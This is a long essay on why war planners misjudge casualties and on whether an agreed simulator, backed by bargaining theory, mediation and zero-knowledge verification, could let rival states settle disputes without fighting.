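Being the attacker doesn't explain the pattern, because the American planners of 1991 and the Japanese planners of 1941 were also attackers. Defenders can be too hopeful as well. Sullivan recalls that American war plans, which the military had gamed many times, called for troops in the Philippines to retreat to the Bataan Peninsula if Japan invaded. Shortly before the 1941 invasion, General Douglas MacArthur decided to try to beat the Japanese on the beaches instead, and his forces were out of position when the Japanese landed.

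The forecaster's purpose fits these cases better. People committed to a plan were usually too optimistic about it, while people looking for dangers were usually too pessimistic. Kahneman and Lovallo argue in *Timid choices and bold forecasts* (1993) that decision-makers are too optimistic because they tend to treat their problem as unique and base their forecast on the plan itself, ignoring how similar efforts turned out. The strategist's curse adds to this optimism because planners, unlike outside analysts, choose among plans.

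The pessimistic errors can be partly deliberate. If one missing hospital bed does ten times as much harm as one empty bed, a planner should provide enough beds for about 91% of the possible outcomes, even though that is usually far more than the most likely number and so a poor forecast. This reasoning doesn't justify an estimate more than 30 times too high, though, unless the planners thought a far bloodier war was quite possible.

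*The Rubicon Theory of War* offers a rival explanation: fear is widespread in peacetime, but people become overconfident once they believe that war is coming. This fits Russia's leaders in 2022 but not the US Army's planners, who still expected heavy casualties in February 1991, after the Gulf War had begun. The theory may describe the leaders who decide to go to war better than the staffs who plan for casualties.

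The table is too small and selective to settle the question, but an experiment could help. Researchers could give several hundred officers the same information about a coming operation and randomly assign each one to write the attack plan, plan the medical support or predict the result. Each officer would also privately record a best guess of the casualties. If these guesses differed by task, the task would be biasing the officers' beliefs. If only the official planning figures differed, the officers would be making sensible allowances, and a government could get a better forecast by also asking for their best guesses.

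## When a shared forecast could replace a war

Even a flawed forecast could prevent a war if both enemies believed it. Fighting kills people and destroys property, so both sides would have done better to agree at the start to whatever settlement ends the war. Suppose two countries, A and B, fight for two years over a province, and A ends up with 60% of it. If both governments had foreseen this, they could have drawn the same border in peacetime and avoided the deaths and destruction.

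Governments rarely know in advance how a war will end. The German sociologist Georg Simmel wrote in *The Sociology of Conflict* (1904) that exact knowledge of the two sides' comparative strength is the best means of preventing a fight, but that people can often get it only through "the actual fighting out of the conflict." The historian Geoffrey Blainey later claimed that "wars usually begin when two nations disagree on their relative strength." An agreed simulator, meaning a model or game whose result both opponents accept in advance as the basis for a settlement, would in principle resolve that disagreement without a war.

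### The bargaining range

*Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) illustrates the reasoning with two people dividing $100. Either can force a fight, which costs each of them $20 and gives each a 50% chance of taking the whole $100. A fight is therefore worth $30 to each, and both prefer any split that gives each of them more than $30. But if each is certain of winning, each expects a fight to be worth $80, and no split of the $100 would give both that much.

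The general version treats the prize as worth 1. A puts its own chance of winning a war at pA, while B puts A's chance at pB. War would cost A an amount cA and B an amount cB, measured against the value of the prize, so these costs are high if the two countries have little to gain from beating each other. A expects pA − cA from a war and will not accept less. B expects 1 − pB − cB, so it will let A have at most pB + cB. A verdict giving A the share s is acceptable to both only if

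pA − cA ≤ s ≤ pB + cB.

The shares that satisfy this condition make up the bargaining range, the set of settlements that both sides prefer to fighting. The range exists only if the two sides' disagreement about A's chances, pA − pB, is no larger than their combined costs of war, cA + cB. If they agree completely, the range always exists, because war always costs something.

### How far the estimates have to move

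Suppose A puts its chance of winning at 0.7, B puts A's chance at 0.4, and war would leave each of them worse off by 0.1 of the disputed stake. A will not accept less than 0.6 of the stake, and B will not give up more than 0.5. Splitting the difference at 0.55 fails because each side expects to do better by fighting.

The two governments then run a simulator, which puts A's chance at 0.5. Neither fully trusts it, so each moves its estimate only halfway toward 0.5. A's estimate falls to 0.6 and B's rises to 0.45. A will now accept a share of 0.5 or more, and B will concede up to 0.55, so any share for A from 0.5 to 0.55 is acceptable to both. If each side had moved only a third of the way, exactly one split would still have been acceptable to both.

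The simulator did not have to be right, either. If it had put A's chance at 0.3 and both sides had again moved halfway, their estimates would have been 0.5 and 0.35. These are as close together as they were with the higher forecast, and both sides would have accepted any share for A between 0.4 and 0.45. The lower forecast would have reduced A's share by a tenth of the prize, but it would not have caused a war. The simulator helps by narrowing the disagreement. Its accuracy matters mainly because a government has little reason to move its estimate toward the output of a model with a poor record.

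Expecting heavier losses from war also makes a settlement easier to reach. In the original example, if each side had expected to lose 0.15 from fighting instead of 0.1, they could have agreed on 0.55 without changing their estimates of who would win. American casualty forecasts before the 1991 Gulf War were too high, an error that should have favored a settlement, but the coalition still attacked.

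### Secrets and false reports

Two sides' estimates are much harder to reconcile when one side has a good reason for its own. Suppose the simulator gives A a 0.5 chance of winning and B believes it, but A has a weapon that B doesn't know about and privately puts its chance at 0.8. A will fight rather than accept less than a 0.7 share of what is in dispute, and B will offer at most 0.6.

Something similar could easily have happened in Ukraine. In January 2022, a settlement based on a simulator that reflected the views of most Western specialists would have given Russia much of what it wanted. Ukraine's government knew its own army and people better than those specialists did, and would have had good reason to refuse it.

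A could try to get a more favorable forecast by revealing its weapon, but then B could prepare for it. If B's preparations cut A's chance of winning from 0.8 to 0.6, B would offer at most 0.7. A already expected 0.7 from a war with the weapon still secret, so it would gain nothing by revealing it.

Fearon finds this problem in the war between Russia and Japan in 1904. Russia's leaders were almost certain they would win. Japan's chief of staff put his country's chances at 50% if it attacked immediately. If Russia's "almost certain" meant 90%, the two sides' estimates of Russia's chances were 40 points apart, and a deal was possible only if their combined losses from fighting came to at least 40% of the value of the stakes. Japan had better spies than Russia and knew how much its own largely untested army had improved. Most historians think Japan would have preferred a compromise. But the Russians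 had no reason to believe Japanese boasts about the army, and explaining the war plan would have helped Russia counter it.

Governments also have reasons to lie. If an extra division would raise A's share by 0.05, A will report one whether or not it exists. B knows this and ignores the report. Fearon shows that when claims carry no penalty, the other side makes the same demand whatever it hears. A government can make its claims more believable by doing something that a weaker or less determined country would avoid, such as mobilizing its army, but that can start the war everyone was trying to prevent. A simulator would therefore add little if it relied on each side's word, and relying on inspections instead would expose the secrets each side most wants to keep.

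Fey and Ramsay, in *Uncertainty and Incentives in Crisis Bargaining*, find that under fairly weak conditions, no bargaining procedure can eliminate the risk of war if both sides remain free to reject the agreement. This would apply to a simulator whose forecast either side could reject. They also find that uncertainty about an enemy's strength is harder to overcome than uncertainty about its costs of fighting, so a simulator would at least address the harder problem.

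A go-between who keeps some information back can reduce the risk. *Mediation and Peace* (Hörner, Morelli and Squintani, 2015) compares an arbitrator who can enforce a decision with a mediator who can only recommend one. The mediator can do just as well by not letting a strong country learn for certain that its opponent is weak. A strong country that learned this would demand more, and a weak country that feared such a demand would not admit its weakness. This suggests publishing a simulator's proposed share without the data behind it. A very low share for B would still reveal to its enemy that B is weak, so the published shares may have to be deliberately imprecise.

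Any verdict that depends on strength has another drawback, which is that it rewards both countries for buying more weapons before the next dispute.

### When both sides agree about their strength

Blainey's claim is incomplete, because countries can agree about their relative strength and still go to war. Suppose A and B are disputing a prize worth 1, and both put A's chance of winning a war at 0.5. A's losses from a war would be 0.1. B's would be either 0.1 or 0.4, depending on how much it cares about the prize, and A thinks the two are equally likely. If A demands 0.6 of the prize, B will give in either way. If A demands 0.9, B will give in only if its losses would be high. Otherwise there will be a war, which is worth 0.4 to A after its losses. The larger demand is worth 0.65 to A on average, so A makes it, and half the time the result is war.

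The two sides already agree about the battles, so more information about them would not help here. But an agreed simulator could still prevent the war if both sides had promised to divide the prize according to its forecast. A would get 0.5, and both sides would prefer that split to fighting, whatever B's costs were. A expects 0.65 from its gamble, however, so it would not make the promise. It might have done so years earlier, before it knew which country would be able to make demands.

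B could announce that it cares enough to fight, but A would have reason to doubt it. In July 1914 Russia warned Germany that it would not tolerate an attack on Serbia. Germany's secretary of state had already predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg," and the warnings had little effect in Berlin. Fearon also notes a common explanation of the Pacific War, that Japan's leaders misjudged whether the United States would fight a long war. The Total War Research Institute's forecast of Japan's defeat assumed that the United States would. To settle such a disagreement, a simulator would have to estimate political will, as the Sigma games did for North Vietnam.

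Countries may not know their own stakes very well either. Sorokin and Winter (2026), in *Informational Effects in Conflict Escalation*, model two sides that keep escalating until one concedes or a disaster ruins both. If the sides start out alike and both learn more about what winning is worth to them, peace becomes more likely, because a side that discovers it has less to gain concedes sooner, and one concession ends the confrontation. If the sides start out unequal, however, improving only one side's knowledge can make disaster more likely. The model contains no offers or compromises, so it is only a rough guide to the effects of an agreed simulator, but it gives a reason to be careful about giving one side better analysis than the other.

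In A's gamble, whether war breaks out depends on which kind of opponent B turns out to be. *War Is in the Error Term* argues more broadly that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, so whether a particular crisis ends in war is partly chance. If that is right, a simulator could reduce the number of wars without anyone being able to identify one it had prevented.

### Deals that do not last

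*War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) studies why countries may fight even when they have no secrets from each other. They do so when a deal that suits both today will not suit one of them later, and no court or police force can make that country keep its word.

Suppose A has a 30% chance of winning a war this year but will have a 70% chance from next year on. The prize is worth 1 a year, and a war would permanently destroy a fifth of its value. If B fights now, it has a 70% chance of winning a prize worth 0.8 a year, which averages 0.56 a year. If B waits, A will be able to get 0.56 a year by fighting, so B will have to concede that much and keep only 0.44.

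A would promise to accept 0.3 a year forever, since fighting now is worth only 0.24 to A. That would leave B with 0.7. But nothing would stop A from demanding 0.56 next year. B foresees this and attacks now. If B cared enough about the long run, it would still attack even if it were offered the entire prize this year.

In Powell's model, war follows when the shift in power is large and fast compared with the damage from fighting. If governments value the future almost as much as the present, B attacks when the change in A's chance of winning, multiplied by the fraction of the prize that survives a war, is larger than the fraction that a war destroys. Here 0.4 × 0.8 is 0.32, which is more than 0.2, so B attacks.

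An accurate forecast can make this problem worse. If B had not noticed that A was about to become stronger, a simulator that projected both armies ten years ahead would give B a reason to attack at once. German leaders took greater risks in 1914 partly because they expected Russia's army to keep growing.

A settlement can also cause the shift in power. In 1939 Stalin demanded that Finland give up some small islands near Leningrad. The Finns refused, largely because they thought he would use the islands to press for more, and the Soviet Union invaded. Both countries had wanted to avoid war. The Finns could have used a simulator to estimate what they would probably lose by fighting, but not to predict whether Stalin would stop at the islands.

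The advantage of striking first creates a similar problem. Suppose both sides agree that A has a 70% chance of winning if it attacks first and a 40% chance if B does, and that each would lose the equivalent of 10% of the prize by fighting. A is tempted to attack if it has less than 60% of the prize, and B is tempted if A has more than 50%, so any division gives at least one side a reason to attack. Fearon doubts that this advantage has often been enough to cause a war by itself, but it does leave less room for a deal.

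Powell thinks that theories that attribute war to missing information explain some wars badly. Britain knew little about Hitler's aims for much of the 1930s and made one concession after another. As it learned more, it became more certain that he wanted more than it could accept, and it went to war in 1939. Civil wars raise the same doubt. Of the 123 that began between 1945 and 1999, 70 lasted at least five years. After a few years of fighting, each side usually has a good idea of what the other can do, so the two sides would have learned little from a simulator.

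### Prizes that resist division and leaders who want war

Some prizes are hard to share, as in the dispute over which prince would take the Spanish throne, which led to the Franco-Prussian War of 1870. Fearon argues that governments can usually solve this problem by paying each other, bringing in other issues, taking turns or drawing lots. Mafia families have apparently used lotteries to share out construction contracts. Fearon thinks the obstacle is usually domestic politics, since nationalism has made it much harder for leaders to trade territory than it was for eighteenth-century princes.

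Powell adds that two sides can make a deal even over a prize that cannot be divided. If A would have a 60% chance of winning it in a war, both sides would do better with a lottery that gave A the same chance, because they would avoid the losses of fighting. A combat model that draws random numbers could serve as this lottery. The two sides would run it once, and the winner would take the prize.

The loser would then have a strong reason to back out. If A lost the lottery, it would get nothing, but it could still expect 0.5 from fighting if war costs 0.1. Powell compares such a scheme to arbitration, which saves a company the cost of a lawsuit only if the losing side can't sue afterward. Using a simulator to divide the prize is therefore safer than using it to pick a winner. If the prize can be divided and A gets 0.55 of it, A has no reason to fight a war from which it expects only 0.5.

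All these calculations treat each country as one person who suffers the war's losses. Real leaders can gain popularity or hold on to power while soldiers and taxpayers suffer those losses. Fearon leaves such leaders out of the model but considers them very important in practice. In the first example, the simulator moved the two estimates to 0.6 and 0.45, which made a deal possible. If A's leader expected to gain 0.1 personally from the war instead of losing 0.1, the leader would demand 0.7, and B would still offer no more than 0.55. Simmel saw this limit too, arguing that people can replace fighting with something else when it is a means to an end, but not when they want the fight itself.

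### Whether rational enemies can both be too hopeful

The case for an agreed simulator depends heavily on the idea that wars start because both sides expect to do well. In *Mutual Optimism and War*, Fey and Ramsay (2007) argue that fully rational opponents cannot go to war for this reason. In their example, Alice and Bob each roll a die and see only their own number. If both agree to play, each pays a small fee and the higher number wins. If either declines, nothing happens.

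Alice rolls a 4 and at first likes her chances. But Bob will not agree to play with a 3 or less, so if he agrees, he has at least a 4, and the best Alice can hope for is a tie. She should therefore play only with a 5 or a 6. Bob reasons the same way, so a 5 is no longer good enough either. That leaves only players with a 6, who would tie and pay the fee for nothing, so nobody plays. Similarly, a general who sees that the enemy is willing to fight should conclude that the enemy has favorable information of its own, and become less hopeful about winning.

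The proof requires that war happen only if both sides choose it, so either can opt for a settlement at the last moment. *Mutual Optimism as a Rationalist Explanation of War*, a 2011 reply by Slantchev and Tarar, objects that this lets one country impose peace on another that would rather fight. It instead uses the standard model, in which one country makes an offer and the other accepts it or goes to war.

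Suppose B has a 70% chance of winning a war if its army is strong and a 30% chance if it is weak. A doesn't know which, and each side loses 0.1 of the value of what is in dispute if they fight. B would accept an offer of 0.6 even if it were strong, which would leave A with 0.4, but only a weak B would accept 0.2. If A thinks the two are equally likely, the low offer gives it 0.5 on average, which is more than 0.4, so A makes the low offer and a strong B fights. War breaks out in this model only when A is hopeful enough to make the low offer and B is strong enough to reject it, so Slantchev and Tarar conclude that mutual optimism does cause war.

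Fey and Ramsay had anticipated this example. Once B rejects the offer, A knows that B is strong and would rather raise its offer than fight, so only B is still hopeful when war begins. If the two had a telephone line then, they would settle. Slantchev and Tarar reply that A can remain hopeful even after a rejection if there are more than two possible levels of strength. They add that if A could always stop a war by reopening talks, it would never have to concede anything.

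Slantchev and Tarar's model is closer to real crises because it lets a dissatisfied country attack without its enemy's consent. Fey and Ramsay (2011), in *Mutual Optimism and Choosing to Fight*, also consider models in which either side can start a war, and find that war and mutual optimism can each occur without the other. Much of the remaining dispute is about whether war is caused by A's optimism or by the risky low offer that A's optimism leads it to make. The answer hardly matters for an agreed simulator, because credible evidence that B was strong would have led A to make the higher offer.

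A more important condition of the 2007 proof is that the two sides hold the same beliefs about how wars go before they receive any secret information. The result still holds if leaders ignore some unwelcome facts, but it can fail if they start from different beliefs. Fearon notes that war is complicated enough for analysts with identical facts to reach different conclusions. He also knew of no clear case in which leaders facing a stubborn enemy lowered their estimate of their own chances, as the dice players would. He therefore suggests that difficulty in understanding war may cause more disagreements about strength than secrets do. If so, the two governments could start by running the same public facts through the same simulator, which could narrow some of these disagreements without either side revealing anything.

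## Building a simulator that both sides would trust

An agreed simulator would need rules that both sides accept, inputs that both can check, protection for military secrets, an operator that neither side controls, and a reason for the side that dislikes the result to abide by it. Rivals have met some of these requirements separately, mostly in disputes with less at stake than in a war.

### Agreeing on the rules

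People tried to replace battles with smaller contests long before they had computers. Herodotus, in *Histories* (1920 translation), says Sparta and Argos each agreed to send 300 men to fight for a border district called Thyrea. The rest of both armies went home so they could not help the losing side. By nightfall only two Argives and one Spartan were alive. The Argives ran home to report a victory, while the Spartan stayed and stripped the enemy dead. The next day Argos claimed to have won because more of its men had survived, and Sparta claimed to have won because its man had stayed on the battlefield. The argument turned into a battle between the full armies, which Sparta won after heavy losses on both sides.

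Herodotus wrote about a century later, so some of this may be legend. Ancient history includes many such contests, "always to the same effect," according to Arieti in *The Battle of Champions*. In this story, the two cities had not agreed on what counted as winning or who would decide. A computer model avoids the first problem because its programmers have to define victory before they run it. But each city still had nearly its whole army, so the loser could hope to do better in a real battle. The same would be true after a computer simulation, which would leave both armies untouched.

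Governments have accepted a shared model more easily in disputes about money or pollution. At the Law of the Sea talks in the 1970s, they disagreed about what companies should pay to mine metals from the deep seabed. India proposed an upfront fee of $60 million per site, and the United States wanted none. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) had built a model that calculated a mining project's profits under any set of charges. It showed that a large fee due years before a mine earned anything could make mining unprofitable, but that companies could afford a smaller one. Both delegations changed their positions.

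*The computer as mediator* (Sebenius, 1982) finds that models that seem independent and credible can help negotiators give up a position because of a calculation, without appearing to give in to an opponent. The MIT model of deep seabed mining had no record of successful predictions, because nobody was mining the seabed commercially. That is encouraging for a war simulator, which would have a poor record or none.

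Sebenius also notes that a model can help negotiators make use of their differences. If poor countries expect large mining profits and companies expect small ones, both may like a deal with a low fixed fee and a high share of profits. This doesn't work for a disagreement about who would win a war, because if the two sides settle, no war will show who was right. Even in the mining case, agreement on the model left other disagreements unresolved. The United States refused to sign the finished treaty in 1982, largely because of its seabed mining rules.

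The RAINS model had more influence. It calculates how air pollution spreads across Europe, the damage it does and the cost of reducing it. *How Science and Policy Combined to Combat Air Pollution Problems* (Hordijk and Amann, 2007) explains how RAINS shaped a 1994 agreement among 33 governments to cut sulfur emissions, which cause acid rain. Negotiators had planned for every country to cut its emissions by 60%. RAINS showed that they could protect forests and lakes better, and save several billion euros a year, if countries made larger cuts where these were cheap or did the most good. In 1992 the negotiators asked for a range of scenarios. In the one they chose, the share of ecosystems receiving more acid than they could tolerate would fall from 30% to 7%. They signed it with minor changes.

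Hordijk and Amann both led work on RAINS, so they may overrate its importance, but their explanation of why governments trusted it is plausible. People from many countries built the model at an institute in Austria funded by scientific organizations in both the East and the West. The builders reviewed the input data with each government and published it. Officials could learn to use the model in a few hours and test their own ideas.

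The stakes were very different from those of a war. All the governments wanted less acid rain and were mainly arguing about how to share the cost. A country could reveal how much sulfur its power stations emitted without weakening its defenses. If the model was wrong, the governments could correct the error in the next agreement, but a country that gave up a province because of a faulty simulation might never get it back.

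### Checking the inputs

Starting in 1973, NATO and the Warsaw Pact spent more than 15 years in Vienna negotiating cuts to their forces in Central Europe. *Negotiating European Security* (Brady, 1981) shows that they could not agree on how many soldiers were in the region. The Pact said it had 805,000 ground troops there at the start of 1976. Western estimates were more than 150,000 higher.

In 1978 the Pact accepted NATO's proposal to limit each side to about 700,000 ground troops, but only if NATO accepted the Pact's troop figures. The limit was useless without an agreed count, because the Pact would have had to remove 105,000 troops by its own figures and more than 255,000 by Western estimates.

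Jonathan Dean, who had led the American delegation, explained the deadlock in The Christian Science Monitor's *Soviets and US* in 1986. The Pact's governments thought secrecy gave them a military advantage, and said that more detailed figures would reveal how ready their divisions were. Dean suspected that some Soviet divisions had fewer soldiers than the West believed. If so, the Soviet Union was hiding a weakness, and revealing it would have reassured NATO. To get around the dispute, NATO proposed in December 1985 that the United States withdraw 5,000 troops and the Soviet Union 11,500, and that inspectors then count those who remained. But the talks ended in early 1989 without an agreement.

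The Pact published new figures that January, as part of a much wider change in Soviet policy. They still differed significantly from NATO's, but one American official called them "in the right ballpark," according to the Los Angeles Times' *East Bloc Data on Conventional Forces May Ease Talks*. The newspaper's *East Bloc Reveals Troop Strength Data* reported that NATO by then cared less about agreeing on a starting count than about limits it could verify. In November 1990 the two alliances signed a treaty that limited tanks, artillery and other weapons and allowed inspections, although four Western countries were still questioning the Soviet data.

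A simulator could not avoid the problem by setting a limit and checking it later, as an arms treaty can, because it needs data on what each side has now. Troop numbers are among the simplest inputs. The simulator would also need figures for training, ammunition and the range of each missile, and each side would have a reason to dispute any figure that reduced its share.

### Proving a claim without revealing the secret

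Inspections can also reveal too much. Cryptographers have a partial solution called a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Glaser, Barak and Goldston explain it with marbles in *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol*.

Alice has two bags and wants to prove to Bob that they contain the same number of marbles, without revealing how many. She prepares ten pairs of buckets. For each pair, she picks a large random number and puts that many marbles in both buckets. Bob chooses nine pairs and checks that the two buckets in each pair match. Alice then empties one bag into each bucket of the remaining pair, and Bob counts the marbles in both. If the totals match, he can be fairly sure that the bags did too, because if Alice had rigged one pair to hide a difference, there was only a one in ten chance that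 he would leave that pair unchecked. He can't work out how many marbles were in the bags, because he doesn't know how many were already in the buckets.

In the version for nuclear weapons, an inspector compares two warheads instead of bags, one of which both sides accept as genuine. The inspector sends neutrons through each warhead, and detectors count the ones that pass through. Beforehand, the country that owns the warheads secretly loads both sets of detectors with the same random counts. Each reading is meaningless alone, but the two readings match only if the warheads do. In computer simulations, the method detected the removal of 800 grams of plutonium from a simplified model of a warhead's core. The inspector also chooses at random which detectors to use on which warhead. According to slides by Glaser and Goldston (2015), this gives the inspector 50% confidence after one round and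 95% after five.

Glaser, Barak and Goldston published a fuller version as *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (2014). A team that included Glaser and Goldston later compared real test objects in a laboratory, as Cosmos' *Fake nuclear warheads exposed with neutron imaging* reports. The method can show that two objects are the same, but not that a country has declared all its warheads. Much of what decides a war, such as war plans and soldiers' willingness to fight, isn't an object that a detector could compare with a reference copy.

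A related technique, secure multi-party computation, lets several parties calculate a result from their secret numbers without revealing them. Suppose three countries want to know how many tanks they have in total. One has 500 and splits this number into three random pieces, such as 812, −1,140 and 828. It keeps one piece and gives one to each of the others, and they do the same with their own numbers. Each country then announces the sum of the pieces it holds, and the three sums add up to the total. No country can work out another's number unless two of them cooperate. More elaborate versions can run whole programs on secret data, though much more slowly than normal.

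Two enemies could in principle run a combat model this way, but the result could reveal a secret. Suppose the model divides the prize in proportion to fighting strength under Lanchester's square law, and both armies are equally skilled. If A has 1,000 fighters and receives a fifth of the prize, B's strength must be four times A's, so A can calculate that B has 2,000 fighters. A more complex model would reveal less, because many different armies could produce the same result. But A would still learn from a surprisingly bad result that B had something hidden. The calculation also doesn't check whether the secret numbers are true, so it would have to be combined with inspections or proofs.

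### Revealing a secret on conditions

If countries could prove their strength without harming themselves, secrecy might end even without a simulator. The strongest would reveal its army, then the next strongest would do the same to avoid looking weaker than it was, and so on until only the weakest had nothing to gain. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) shows how this can fail. In its example, one country's army is either strong or weak, and the country has a weak point in one of two places. Inspectors assessing the army would also discover the weak point. The other country would attack the weak point if it knew where it was, but it would not guess, because a wrong guess would be too harmful. A strong country may therefore refuse inspection and end up at war.

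The example adapts Slantchev and Tarar's model, in which A gambles on a low offer that only a weak B accepts. With the same numbers as before, the gamble is worth 0.5 of the prize to A, and a strong B expects 0.6 from the war. Suppose A could bind itself to give a strong B 0.65 and a weak B 0.2, and to leave the weak point alone. B could then safely let the inspectors in. There would be no war, A would average 0.575 instead of 0.5, and a strong B would get 0.65 instead of 0.6.

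DiGiovanni and Clifton prove a general version of this. Each side submits a device, such as a computer program, that can read the other side's device and determine what to reveal and do. If the other device commits to the agreed deal, it reveals its owner's secrets. Otherwise, it reveals nothing and punishes the other side. Such devices can sustain any possible deal that gives each side at least as much as it could get if the other side punished it, including every deal in which nothing is wasted on fighting.

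The assumptions are demanding. Each side must be unable to break its commitment or fake what it reveals, and both must start with the same beliefs about how likely each kind of army is. The proof shows only that a peaceful deal can hold, so the sides would still have to agree on which one. DiGiovanni and Clifton acknowledge that no present human institution or AI system can make such commitments and disclosures. They imagine AI systems placing copies of themselves in a sealed box, where the copies could read each other's code and report only the agreed result. The box would delete its contents if a copy tried to send out anything else. Software may eventually suit this job better than human inspectors, who can't forget what they have seen.

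### Finding a neutral operator

In the warhead check, the owner has to be certain that the equipment leaks no information, and the inspector has to be certain that nobody has tampered with it. A simulator's operator would have to meet the same two demands.

The operator also has to decide how much to tell each side. Hörner and colleagues describe a mediator who can't enforce a deal, and an invented example shows how such a mediator prevents wars by keeping secrets. Two countries dispute a prize worth 1, and each has a two-thirds chance of being strong rather than weak. War destroys a fifth of the prize. A strong country that fights a weak one takes the remaining 0.8, while two evenly matched countries can each expect 0.4. Each country tells the mediator privately whether it is strong, and the mediator follows a rule that both know.

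| Reports | What the mediator does |
|---|---|
| Both weak | Recommends an even split |
| One strong, one weak | Recommends 0.8 for the strong country five times in six, and an even split one time in six |
| Both strong | Recommends an even split one time in four, and otherwise quits, which leads to war |

A strong country that is offered an even split doesn't know whether its opponent is weak. Under this rule, the chance that it is weak is one in four, so fighting would be worth 0.25 × 0.8 + 0.75 × 0.4, or 0.5. The split is worth the same, so the strong country has no reason to refuse it. A weak country has no reason to claim to be strong, because the mediator might then quit and leave it in a war it would lose. With the mediator, war breaks out a third of the time. If the two countries told each other the truth directly, war would break out at least 40% of the time, because a strong country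 would always demand 0.8 from a weak one.

The mediator has to be willing to walk away and let a war happen, or weak countries will start to lie. Hörner and colleagues concede that if the mediator can't credibly promise to do this, mediation may be no better than direct talks. The United Nations seems unlikely to run a simulator if that meant deliberately letting some wars happen.

Casella, Friedman and Perez Archila (2020), in *Mediating Conflict in the Lab*, tested the theory on people dividing a resource, with a computer as the mediator. The computer followed the best possible rule, which the players knew. They were more honest with the computer than with each other, especially about being weak, but they did not reach peaceful settlements more often.

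One reason is that the best rule leaves little room for error. If a few weak countries in the example claim to be strong, an even split becomes stronger evidence that the opponent is weak. If the chance that the opponent is weak rises from 25% to 30%, a strong country does better to fight, because fighting is worth 0.52 and an even split is worth 0.5. Most weak players in the experiment lost little by departing from their best strategy, but together these departures caused many more conflicts. The designer of a simulator should therefore prefer a rule that still works when some people lie or miscalculate, even if it would prevent fewer wars among perfect players.

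### Giving the loser a reason to obey

A treaty could require each side to leave a deposit with a third country and forfeit it for ignoring the verdict. If a verdict gives A 0.4 of the prize and A expects 0.5 from fighting, a deposit worth more than 0.1 of the prize would make obeying the better choice for A. But Russia kept fighting in Ukraine after Western governments froze about $300 billion of its reserves, so a deposit might have to be enormous. Both sides would also have to trust the country holding the money.

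In *Causes of War*, Baliga and Sjöström (2024) find that a country's best bargaining strategy can include a calculated risk of war even when it can write and enforce any contract it likes. Like Fey and Ramsay, they conclude that no bargaining procedure can guarantee peace when countries have secrets about their strength. DiGiovanni and Clifton get a better result because they assume countries can prove how strong they are.

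Some people have hoped that machines could fight in place of soldiers. In *Blood and robots*, Gartzke (2019) asks whether this would allow wars without human deaths or whether the logic of war would still require human sacrifice. A country whose robots had lost could still send people to fight, much as the armies of Sparta and Argos fought after their champions had.

### How far the idea has got

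No two governments are known to have let a simulation settle a military dispute. The most direct proposals come from informal discussions about advanced AI. In one, two AI systems on the verge of war would simulate it and divide the prize according to the result. They would first sign a treaty covering every possible result, so a side that lost to a secret weapon would learn about the weapon only after it was bound by the treaty. But an offer to sign can hint at such a weapon. If A is confident of winning and B is eager to run the simulation, A may suspect that B has a secret weapon and delay signing while it looks for a defense.

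Greater intelligence might not remove such problems. Clifton's *When would AGIs engage in conflict?* considers whether highly capable AI systems might still fight in ways that leave all of them worse off.

Rivals have played games together, but with more modest aims. In 2011, CSIS and a Chinese research institute held two joint exercises on cyberattacks. Officials from both countries took part, and participants discussed how they would respond to an attack, including one from the other country. The organizers wanted to prevent a misunderstanding from turning into a war, and the exercises produced no binding result.

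Two rival governments could build a model together and use it to forecast a war in which neither was fighting. They would have to agree on the rules, the data and who would run the model, but would not have to reveal secrets about their own forces. They could then see whether the shared forecast was more accurate than their separate ones, which would give them some evidence about whether to trust the model in a dispute of their own.
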